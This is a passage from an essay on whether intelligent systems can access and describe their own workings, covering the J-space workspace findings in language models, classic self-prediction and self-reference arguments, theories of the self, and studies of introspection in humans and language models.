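Routine processing seems to depend much less on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, the direction for "Spanish" was active. After the researchers replaced it with the direction for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for hello, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, a model that has to break lines at a certain width tracks how many characters it has written, but this count appeared in the J-space only when a question required it.

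Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was likely to write next. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out a chain of thought.

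### How much lies outside it

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Variance measures how much the activations differ, not how much they contribute to the processing, so this figure does not show that at least 90 per cent of the processing happens outside the J-space. About 25 J-space directions are active at a time, but several may express one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any point. The method detects only concepts with their own token, so it probably misses some of what the model can share between its parts.

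The model's weights seem suited to broadcasting. Blocks of units in the middle layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and certain attention heads copy them from one position in the text to another. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that the method selects directions with large effects on later layers. The finding that these directions have wide influence may therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose them.

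Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms carry the contents to other parts of the model. A workspace in the original sense must also connect specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules.

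Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark, but they have a stake in it because it applies their own theory. They also describe important differences from the brain. In the brain, recurrent loops sustain the workspace and, they think, specialised neurons with long connections carry its contents, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network. Information also enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, which they call *ignition*.

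Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they gave the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from just over a third of the way through the network, the activations mostly settled on one country. The researchers say it is unclear whether this resembles the competition for entry in the brain.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. He is convinced that language models have a working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace. He suggests that if many of a network's circuits use the same concept, the network benefits from representing it consistently, much as good code has clear interfaces. If only one circuit uses another's result, the two may not need the shared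 format.

### Hidden from the parts, open to observers

Information hiding limits what each part of a system can use, but it doesn't limit what an outside observer can examine. For example, a model's count of the characters in a line is usually absent from the J-space, where the model could report it or reason with it, yet researchers had already found the count in the activations and worked out what it was for.

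Dividing a system into modules can leave an observer with much less to study. If 1,000 components all affect one another, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If they form ten modules of 100 that interact only through simple interfaces, there are 49,500 pairs inside the modules and 45 pairs of modules. Someone who studies one module can also ignore the insides of the other nine.

The J-space gives some reason to doubt that Fodor's pessimism about reasoning applies to language models. At least some of their flexible reasoning, which requires many parts to use the same information, goes through a small set of representations that people can read as words. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, first 21, then 42, then 49 became prominent in successive layers. But the J-space doesn't show how the model computes its intermediate results, and Gurnee and colleagues could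 not make sense of some of the words they found there. The tasks were also far simpler than deciding between scientific theories, the sort of reasoning Fodor had in mind.

The evidence that learned networks need modules is weak. In a transformer, each layer can use any direction in the activations it receives, so if one circuit doesn't use another's results, the cause is its weights rather than a fixed barrier. In 2013, Jeff Clune and two colleagues published experiments in which they evolved small networks to recognise patterns. Selecting for accuracy alone usually produced networks without clear modules, but adding selection for fewer connections produced modular ones. The modular networks adapted faster to new tasks, though the others could also perform well.

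Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space directions and showed that flexible reasoning depends on information shared between the model's parts. To show that it also depends on hiding information, researchers would have to make the hidden information available and find that the model became less capable. Making one piece available, the character count, did no obvious harm. When a question required the count, it appeared in the J-space and the model nearly always answered correctly. Sharing everything at once might be different, because the J-space holds about six unrelated words and would quickly fill up. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether a model trained with a wider channel would reason better, or whether its parts would have more trouble picking out what they need.

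## Whether a system can hold a complete account of itself

A language model might be unable to give a complete account of itself even if engineers widened its shared channel until every part could use everything the other parts computed. According to several arguments, most of them older than deep learning, no system can give such an account, whether it is a brain or a machine. If these arguments are correct, every intelligent system is partly opaque to itself.

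### Hayek's classifying machine

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), described the brain as an apparatus for classifying. In his view, a brain explains an event by building a model of it from elements it can already classify. Hayek claimed that such an apparatus must always be more complex than the things it classifies, and therefore that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. He thought people could still understand the principle by which brains work, much as they can understand how clocks work without knowing exactly how fast a particular one will run.

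Hayek supported the claim by counting. If an apparatus classifies an object under n headings, such as red or not red and round or not round, the object's complexity is n. But the apparatus has to respond differently to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of headings. With 20 headings, the object has a complexity of 20 and the apparatus a complexity of 1,048,576. His other example is a calculating machine that can show no number higher than 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, another 499,999,999 pairs that add up to one less, and so on. The number of calculations the machine can do is therefore far higher than any number it can show.

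The calculating machine is a weaker example than it looks. The number of such pairs is 500,000,000 squared, or 250 quadrillion, an 18-digit number. An operator could calculate it in parts on the same machine and read the result as two nine-digit halves.

The general argument has a similar flaw, because it measures the apparatus and the object in different ways. Twenty switches have over a million possible settings, but describing their current settings takes only 20 statements. If we describe the apparatus as we describe the object, by listing its properties, the gap between n and 2ⁿ disappears. A full description would also have to cover the wiring, and whether it fits in the apparatus's own memory depends on how short the description can be made.

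Hayek also argued that a complete explanation of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of the second picture, and so on without end. This regress argument does not depend on counting and is harder to dismiss. Later writers have relied on it too.

### A prediction that the machine can read

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine cannot predict its own future, even in a world that follows strict laws. As Takács recounts, Popper derived this from Gödel's work in logic, but another version of the argument requires almost no logic.

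A machine is built to display either 0 or 1 at noon. In the morning, one of its parts, the predictor, calculates which digit the machine will display. The machine then reads the prediction and displays the other digit, so the prediction is wrong however much computing power the predictor has. A correct prediction p would have to satisfy p = 1 − p, which is true only if p is ½, and the machine can display only 0 or 1.

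Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. It uses a table that lists every program down the side and the text of every program along the top. Each cell records what one program does when given one text, so the cells on the diagonal record what each program does with its own text. A program that does the opposite of what every diagonal cell records can't be on the list. Turing's proof about programs that stop uses this step, and *Undecidability everywhere?* applies it to a routine meant to predict the program that calls it. In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*, David Wolpert proves that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because no computer's prediction can be the opposite of itself.

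The argument is sound, but it has nothing to do with intelligence or complexity, since a lamp and a switch are enough to build the contrary machine. The argument also doesn't show that systems always fail to predict themselves. A machine that reads the prediction and displays the same digit makes the prediction come true every time, as people do when they say they will have soup and then order it. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) objects that the paradox establishes only the obvious point that nobody can predict an event while acting to prove the prediction wrong.

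Even a system that reacts against predictions can sometimes predict itself, if it has more than two options. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when the polls look good, so that her share of the vote is 75 per cent minus a quarter of the share pollsters forecast. If they forecast 80 per cent, she gets 55. If they forecast 60 per cent, she gets 75 − 15 = 60, and the forecast is right even though everyone has read it. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the voters' reaction changes continuously with the forecast.

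### The limited self-awareness theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy try to turn the regress into a theorem about all agents. They define awareness without reference to feelings. An agent is aware of something if it observes it and has a model that predicts it, and the thing may be one of the agent's own internal processes. They make six assumptions:

- An agent has limited computing resources.
- Every process uses some of them.
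- There is a minimum amount that any process must use.
- Information takes time to travel.
- Awareness of a process can lag behind the process only by a limited time.
- A diagram called the *awareness graph* can faithfully represent which processes are aware of which, with an arrow from each aware process to the process it is aware of.

They first argue that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. Each level would require at least the minimum resources, and a finite agent does not have enough for infinitely many levels.

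According to the theorem, every agent has internal processes that it is unaware of. If some process in the graph has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process and the proof is complete. Otherwise every process has an arrow pointing to it, so a finite graph must contain a loop, such as A monitoring B while B monitors A. Brcic and Yampolskiy then treat a whole group of connected processes as one larger process. Nothing outside the group is aware of it, since no arrows enter from outside, and by the first step it cannot be aware of itself.

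They describe the proof as a sketch, and its first step does not follow from their own definition. They say that a model should be simpler than the process it represents, which means that it can leave things out. For example, Task Manager in Windows lists the programs that a computer is running, including itself, and shows how much memory each one is using. If it also forecast that its own memory use would stay about the same for the next second, it would observe and predict itself without needing a second copy of the list.

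The regress starts only if awareness of a process must include every detail of it, including the awareness itself. But then hardly any process would be aware of anything, because a model simpler than its object always omits something. The treatment of loops is also doubtful. If A and B monitor each other, it isn't clear what remains unmonitored, except perhaps how they interact. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether the graph can contain loops. If it can't, the theorem follows immediately, because a finite chain of monitors must end with one that nothing monitors.

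That last monitor may be a very small part of the agent. Suppose each monitor needs a tenth of the computing power of the process it watches. Monitoring the agent's main work then takes 10 per cent of the computing power used for that work, monitoring the first monitor takes 1 per cent, and monitoring the second takes 0.1 per cent. If the chain stops there, the agent is unaware only of the last monitor, which uses about a thousandth of its computing power. Such an agent is consistent with the theorem, yet few people would call it opaque to itself. The theorem rules out perfect self-awareness, but it gives no reason to think the gaps must be large or important, or that they grow with intelligence.

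### A program that contains its own text

It seems that a program could not contain its own complete text, because the text would have to contain a copy of itself, and the copy another copy. The following instruction shows how to avoid the regress:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it writes out exactly the same instruction, quotation marks included. The quoted words are not a copy of the whole instruction, only of half of it. The reader produces the rest by using those words twice, once as they are and once in quotation marks. A program in the language Python does the same in one line:

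`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The first part stores a text template for the program under the name s, with the marker %r where the template itself should go. The second part replaces the marker with the template in quotation marks and prints the result. During the replacement, Python also turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The output is identical to the program.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick works in general. His *recursion theorem* states that for any program Q that takes two inputs, there is a program P that, given any input x, produces the result Q would produce from x and the complete text of P. Q can do anything a computer can do with a text, so P could count its own instructions, search itself for mistakes or test a modified copy of itself. Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself uses the same division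 of labour, as do living cells. A cell uses its DNA as instructions for making proteins, and when it divides it copies the DNA without interpreting it.

Kleene's theorem therefore refutes the idea that a complete description of a system must be too large to fit inside it. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) similarly concludes that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can possess a complete theory of itself. It adds that such a theory does not make the system omniscient, since no general method can predict everything the system will do.

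*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that for any finite system there is at least one truth about its own limits that it cannot generate, and infers that an AI system that mentions a limitation must be repeating what people told it. But a system that cannot generate one truth about its limits may still be able to generate others. Standard formal systems of arithmetic, for example, can represent their own proofs as numbers and can prove one of their fundamental limits from their own axioms: if they are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency.

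### Programs that inspect and rewrite themselves

The text of a program does not include what the program is doing at a given moment. Brian Cantwell Smith designed the programming language 3-Lisp in the early 1980s to give programs access to that information as well. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs step by step. In 3-Lisp, a program can pause and receive information that normally only its interpreter has: the expression it is working on, the current values of its variables, and a description of what remains to be done. It can change any of these and then resume.

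The interpreter is a 3-Lisp program, so another interpreter runs it, and another runs that one, in an infinite tower. The computer doesn't have to run every level, because all the unaltered levels work the same way. It creates a level only when a program inspects it, which avoids the regress that Brcic and Yampolskiy consider absurd. A finite machine can therefore give a program access to any level, though never to all of them at once.

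Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, built a small interpreter that inspects a program at every step, not only on request. After each instruction, the interpreter retrieves that instruction's code and runs it again in a second, augmented version of the program, along with extra instructions that can examine the whole original program. This gives the system continuous access to the program it is running, but the augmented version is not itself inspected in this way. They also acknowledge that efficiency limits how much inspection fits into each step when the program is complicated.

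Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design from 2003, would improve itself using a complete description of its own program and hardware. This description and the machine's goal are expressed as axioms. Part of the program searches for a proof that making a particular change to the code now would serve the goal better than continuing to search. If it finds one, it makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Gödel's theorem means that some improvements would have no proof, so the machine would never make them. In practice, useful proofs about complicated programs are also extremely hard to find, and nobody has built a Gödel machine that does anything difficult.

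The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune and others described in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It edits the code of a programming assistant, tests each new version on programming tasks, and builds on the versions that do well. That code directs a large language model whose opaque weights stay fixed, so the system rewrites only the part of itself that people can already read.

### What a finite system can and cannot do

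These arguments seem to conflict because "a complete account of itself" can refer to four different abilities.

A program can store its own code, by Kleene's recursion theorem. In practice this is even easier, because a computer keeps each program in memory that the program can usually read. Brains can't read their own connections this way, but that results from how brains developed and need not hold for other intelligent systems.

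A system can also inspect any part of itself it chooses, as 3-Lisp shows. A language model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than it can take in as text at once, but engineers could give it a tool for looking up any weight or saved activation. Access alone would not explain the numbers to the model, just as it does not explain them to researchers.

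There is a real limit on whether a system can monitor everything it does while it runs, but the limit does not come from having to record every act of recording. The loan program described earlier logs all its steps. One rule at the top of the log, stating that the program adds a line after each step, covers the writing of every line, because anyone with the rule and the log can work out when the program wrote each one. If every line instead required another line to report it, the program would never get past its first step.

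A system can't hold a separate, up-to-date record of its entire state. If a machine with 1,000 switches uses 100 of them for the record, the record can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, while the whole machine has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the record can't capture most differences between settings. It could be complete only if its 100 switches determined the positions of the other 900, and those 900 would then add nothing to what the machine can store. Updating the record also takes time and changes the state it describes.

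The limit is much less severe when a system examines its past. Some debugging tools save a program's starting state and all its outside inputs, then rerun the program to reconstruct any earlier moment. A system with such a tool and enough spare time could examine anything it had done, although it would fall further behind if it tried to examine everything. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has this problem because he takes a year to write about the first day of his life.

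A system can often predict its own actions approximately, and in special cases exactly, but no method can always work. One obstacle is that the system may read the prediction and act against it, which is the diagonal argument. Another is time. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines predicting a machine as finding its result faster than the machine does. A system that tries to predict itself by running a complete simulation of itself will never finish, because each simulation starts by running another. If it finds a shortcut to its own answer, it has only reached the answer sooner, and the steps it skipped were unnecessary.

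The last two limits apply to every finite system, so intelligent systems are intrinsically opaque to themselves in a narrow sense. None can have a full, current record of its own state, or a reliable way to foresee everything it will do. But these limits aren't specific to intelligence, since they apply equally to a pocket calculator. A finite system could still have far more access to its own workings than people have. It could also have a simplified model of itself, which some theories of consciousness treat as essential.

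### Observers with more resources

An outside observer could still have the complete account. Hayek writes that a brain of a higher order of complexity might explain ours, though not itself, and that people might even build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what it will do. An observer can record whatever an agent leaves unmonitored. For example, an observer with enough spare memory to record 1,000 switches can store every setting of the 1,000-switch machine and still use the rest of its memory for other work.

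More resources also solve the problem of time. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* gives the example of checking whether a text reads the same backwards. A machine with one tape needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the text's length, while a machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to the length. For a text of 1,000 letters, that is roughly a million steps compared with a few thousand, so the two-tape machine can predict the one-tape machine's answer long before it arrives. Engineers can likewise predict a language model's output by running a copy on faster hardware with the same input and random numbers.

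The diagonal argument also fails if the observer keeps the prediction secret, because the contrary machine can defeat only predictions that it can read. Someone who knows how the machine works can write "1" in the morning, seal it in an envelope, and be right at noon. According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Gödel thought a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but noticed that a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it. He concluded that the theory exists and that no mischievous person will ever learn it.

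If Hayek's principle were true, people could never fully explain an AI system more complex than a brain. But the principle rests on his faulty comparison of n with 2ⁿ. It also concerns what a single brain can hold at one time, while researchers work in groups, write things down, study one part after another and use computers. They still need an explanation short enough for people to use.

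## Limited self-access and the sense of being a self

Several theories of the self hold that a system has the sense of being someone only because it has no access to how it produces that sense. They suggest that a machine with far more access to its own workings than people have would lack this sense. If they are right, a system must be partly opaque to itself to have a self, but it would take a further argument to show that intelligence requires a self.

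### Taking a model for oneself

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2005) argues in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, that selves do not exist. He says the brain instead has a self-model, a representation of the whole organism that includes its bodily sensations, emotions and current thoughts.

Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, illustrates this with Philip, a patient of the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran. Philip had lost his left arm but still felt it, frozen in an awkward position. Ramachandran gave him a box with a mirror placed so that the reflection of his right hand appeared where the left would have been. When Philip tried to move both hands together, he saw two moving hands and felt the missing arm move. When he closed his eyes, it froze again. He knew the whole time that the arm was gone, but knowing this did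 not change what he felt.

Metzinger thinks people have a sense of being someone because they cannot attend to the earlier stages of the processing that builds their model of themselves. They therefore don't recognise it as a model, and take what it represents to be simply themselves. Metzinger calls such a model *transparent*, because people look through it like a clean window. The word is confusing here, since a system with a transparent self-model is opaque to itself. Many machines also represent themselves, as a robot does when it keeps track of its own joints, but Metzinger does not think that this alone gives them a sense of being someone.

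He gives two reasons why brains might have developed this way. Ignoring the earlier stages saves computation. It also keeps the brain from endlessly modelling its own modelling, because the brain can't see what lies behind part of the model.

The regress doesn't show that any particular stage has to remain inaccessible, because a system can avoid the regress by inspecting itself only on request, as 3-Lisp programs do. It is much the same regress as the one in Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem about limited self-awareness.

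Metzinger claims that people have a sense of self only if they don't experience their entire self-model as a model. If they did, he predicts, the sense of being someone would disappear. He knows of no clear example, but asks readers to imagine a person who realises during a dream that she is dreaming, and then realises that the "she" in the dream is part of it too. He allows that such a state might still be conscious, so hiding the self-model's nature from the person may not be necessary for consciousness in a broad sense.

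Metzinger does not claim that hiding makes people intelligent, and part of his theory suggests the reverse. People can recognise some of their self-model as a model. For example, they usually experience their reasoning as something they are constructing and may have got wrong. Trust in a friend can feel like plain perception until the friend betrays it, and then it looks like a mistaken belief. Metzinger says this recognisable part of the self-model lets people distinguish appearance from reality about themselves, and that he could not have written his summary without it.

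### Seeing patterns instead of neurons

In *I Am a Strange Loop*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes two ingredients of an "I". The first is a supply of symbols, which are patterns of brain activity that stand for things. People can extend this supply without limit, and it comes to include a symbol for themselves. The second is an inability to sense anything below the level of those symbols. People notice their hopes and beliefs but not the neural activity underlying them, so the "I" seems to be what moves the body.

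Hofstadter thinks a higher-level explanation can be better than a lower-level one. He imagines a huge network of dominoes arranged so that their falls test whether 641 is prime. One domino would fall only if the network found a divisor. If someone asks why it is still standing, one could answer that the domino before it never fell, which is true but unhelpful. A better answer is that 641 is prime, and a person can give it without looking at any of the dominoes.

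Hofstadter calls high-level perception and categorisation "indispensable" to any loop that gives rise to a human self. He uses the second ingredient, the inability to perceive lower levels, to explain why the "I" seems to come from nowhere. A mind that also had access to its neurons might still have an "I" but find it less mysterious. He also doesn't think the workings must stay hidden from science. Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes* includes an earlier remark of his that he sees no Gödel-like obstacle to eventually understanding our minds.

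Physics Today's review of *I Am a Strange Loop* questions Douglas Hofstadter's claim that the "I" is a kind of hallucination. Temperature is also a collective effect that no single molecule has, and the reviewer sees no benefit in calling such effects illusory. The comparison also suggests that the idea of a self could remain useful even if we had access to the details beneath it, just as physicists kept using thermometers after learning about molecules. Science News' *Self as Symbol* compares the symbols in consciousness to a map of Texas, which conveys nothing of the grass and asphalt. A driver with a map can also see the land directly, but introspection doesn't seem to give us a similar view of our neurons.

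### A rough sketch of attention

A brain can't process everything that reaches it, so signals compete and the winners get more processing. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano calls this attention. His *attention schema* theory proposes that the brain controls attention with the help of a simplified model of it, much as it uses a simplified model of the body to move an arm. The model leaves out neurons and competing signals, and represents attention as something like an invisible grasp that the mind has on an object. According to the theory, people describing their awareness are reporting what this model contains, so they describe something that seems to have no physical basis.

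Graziano sees the simplification as good engineering, because a controller that had to consult every neuron would be too slow and most of the detail would not help it. In 2021, Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested whether such a simplified model is useful, using an artificial agent that had to follow a moving target by shifting a small window of attention. The agent learned the task well when it had a display of where its window was, and did badly without the display.

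That supports the claim that a system benefits from a compact model of its own attention. The experiment did not test whether further access would have done harm, because no agent had both the compact model and a way to look up the details. Graziano's theory requires the brain to use a sketch for quick control, but it doesn't require that the brain lack access to anything more, though people do appear to lack it.

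### A program puzzled by its own colours

Graziano introduces his theory by asking how to build a robot that claims to be aware and describes its awareness as people do. Muehlhauser (2017), in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*, reports a small attempt of this kind, a program written by Buck Shlegeris. Illusionists hold that consciousness, as people usually describe it, is an illusion, so they need to explain why people describe it that way. The program is meant to reach some of the puzzling judgements people make about consciousness by ordinary steps.

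The program stores each colour it "experiences" as a number from 0 to 255, arranged in a circle so that 255 is next to 0. Another part, a theorem prover, answers questions. The prover receives only the sizes of the differences between colours, and no information about why it receives nothing else.

Suppose the program has stored the colours 20, 25 and 90. The theorem prover is given that the first two differ by 5, the last two by 65, and the first and last by 70. It can therefore work out that the first colour is more like the second than the third. If someone asks whether the first colour is 20, it can neither prove nor disprove this, so it answers "I don't know". The program treats each colour as having some definite quality but cannot say what the quality is, much as many people feel that red has a definite quality they cannot describe.

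Philosophers have also wondered whether the colours one person sees could be the reverse of what another person sees. The theorem prover assumes that other agents experience the same relations between colours as it does. Another agent might also have stored the three colours as 20, 25 and 90, or it might have stored them as 148, 153 and 218, half a circle further round. The differences are 5, 65 and 70 in both cases, so both fit all the information the theorem prover has. When asked whether two agents always have the same experience of a given hue, it therefore answers that they might or might not.

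In this program, a puzzle about private experience follows from limited access and a little arithmetic. But the program reasons from axioms that Shlegeris wrote, so the puzzle did not arise without his help. Its third humanlike judgement, that nobody can be mistaken about their own experience, comes from a built-in theory of what experiences are, not from limited access. Muehlhauser doesn't think the program gives critics a compelling answer, or that it is close to being something whose interests matter morally. He had hoped that a series of richer programs would make people doubt whether there was anything more to explain, but concluded that this would take much more work than he had expected.

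The program also shows that self-access can easily be separated from ability. The numbers are already in its memory. If Shlegeris passed them to the theorem prover, the program would lose its puzzlement, but it could still answer every question it answered before, as well as whether the first colour was 20.

### What people can report about their choices

People have no such memory to consult, and psychologists have found that they often give wrong reasons for what they do. The best-known evidence is a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had any effect. In other studies, people who had only heard a description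 of a situation gave much the same reasons as those who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour largely by applying common theories of why anyone would do such a thing.

Critics soon pointed out that the shoppers could not have known about the effect of position, because it shows up only when someone counts the choices of a whole group. A quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair if position made no difference, and 40 per cent did. So up to five in eight of those who chose it may not have been influenced by position, and their denials would have been correct. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position may have worked only indirectly. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and switched whenever the next seemed at least as good, then the comparison explains the choice, and the researchers should have asked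 about that instead of position.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of those trials, or at most 26 per cent counting those in which they later said they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. This is called *choice blindness*.

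At least some of the reasons participants gave cannot have been the real ones, because the face in front of them was not the one they had picked. But they may have had access to their real reasons when they chose and lost it within seconds. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants recall in detail how they had decided before they saw the photograph. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases. The interview may have improved their memory of the face rather than their insight into the decision, since remembering the face would be enough to notice the switch. Even so, the result suggests that the usual failure partly reflects what people pay attention to.

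The human evidence that best supports a need for hiding is an experiment that Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991. Students who only rated five strawberry jams agreed fairly well with trained tasters, with a correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation fell to 0.11. So looking for reasons can make a judgement worse. However, the students had no reliable access to the causes of their preferences. They probably wrote down reasons that were easy to put into words, then adjusted their ratings to match. A person with accurate access might not have had this problem, but no experiment on people can test that yet.

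### What language models report about themselves

Researchers can compare a language model's explanation with a record of the process it describes, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with shoppers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the circuits Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn to do at school.

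The model seems to have learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded it for correct sums, which produced the two pathways, and for imitating human text, which is full of explanations about carrying. Nothing in training rewarded it for describing its own pathways. So its mistake is similar to the one Nisbett and Wilson described, and it has a plausible cause that doesn't involve any benefit from hiding how it works.

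Jack Lindsey, one of those researchers, then looked for reports that do depend on a model's internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This influence must run inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read.
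- The model must represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it.

The fourth condition excludes correct answers that a model gives without recognising anything about itself. Suppose researchers stimulate whatever makes a model write "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because of the stimulation. Lindsey had no direct test for this condition, and tried to assess it indirectly by asking the model whether it noticed anything at all before asking what it noticed.

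His method is *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that represents dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the direction while it responded, and asked whether it detected anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model noticed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly.

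Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercially released Claude models claimed to detect one. Injecting the same directions did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. The model detected random directions less often, in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were injected at a greater strength.

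In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model wrote that it detected no injected thought, then that the ocean remained calm. The injection had changed what the model wrote, but the model could not report it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even successful answers often included details he could not verify, such as how the thought felt.

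Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had also injected the direction for "bread" into its activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own, most strongly in Opus 4 and 4.1. It was apparently comparing the word with its earlier activations, which he had altered. People in the photograph experiment made a similar mistake, but the researchers had changed the photograph rather than the participants' memory.

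Others have since repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Ishaan Sinha reported in December 2025 that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model also named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. But it did badly when they changed the task slightly, for instance by asking it to pick the concept from a list. It was much better at judging how strong an injection was. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) found that models could often tell that something had happened but not what, and then guessed common words such as "apple". Lindsey had noticed that one of his models also tended to guess "apple" in false alarms. These results suggest that much of the ability is detecting unusual activity, and that models name the cause less reliably.

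Training also affects how much models report. Lindsey found that models straight from pretraining, before companies train them to act as assistants, did no better than chance once he subtracted false alarms. Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026), who include Lindsey, traced part of the mechanism in an open model. Some features respond to the disturbance and suppress others that would make the model answer "no". When the researchers removed the directions that lead a model to refuse requests, the model detected many more injections, with hardly any more false alarms. If some failures to report come from habits learned in assistant training, those failures can't be necessary for the model's general abilities, most of which come from pretraining.

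The models that introspected best in Lindsey's tests, Opus 4 and 4.1, were also the most capable. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence requires opacity, but it is weak because introspection did not clearly improve with ability among the other models. More importantly, noticing a foreign concept falls far short of explaining how one adds 36 and 59. A model can report many of the intermediate results in the shared channel that Gurnee and colleagues found, but the steps that produce those results mostly happen outside that channel.

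### More access than people have

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argues in *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) that programs can usefully have much greater self-awareness than humans, because programmers can let them read every part of their own state. He considers many features of human self-awareness to be "bugs" that nobody would want in a computer.

His examples are practical. A theorem-proving program should be able to notice that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent results. A program that relies on another could watch the other's intermediate results and restart it if too many were redundant. A machine should know that it will notice a low battery, or that it might not if a sensor is broken. He thought it very useful for a program to know which events it would notice, but saw little use in its being aware that it is aware.

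McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, added that a robot will often have to conclude that it can't answer a question from memory and must look elsewhere. For example, it can't work out by reasoning whether a person in another city is sitting down, and it wastes time if it doesn't realise this. He wrote that some abilities humans lack were already feasible and useful in limited areas. In a 2002 revision, he acknowledged that programs with much introspective knowledge did not yet exist.

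Those programs would have stored beliefs and goals as readable formulas, unlike the activations of a neural network. McCarthy did not want robots to think about themselves mainly in terms of their lowest-level states. He expected hopes, fears and intentions to be worth building in as separate structures, because they last much longer than any particular hardware state. Like Hofstadter and Graziano, he valued a high-level self-model, but he saw no reason to stop a program from inspecting its lower-level states.

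A system can have both a rough sketch of its own processing and a full record of it. A phone shows its owner a battery level of 60 per cent, and a technician can open a menu with the voltage, temperature and charging history. The menu doesn't make the simple figure less useful. A robot could similarly use a rough sketch to control its attention and read the full record when something went wrong. Graziano's reasons for simplification would still apply to the sketch, but they don't count against keeping the record.

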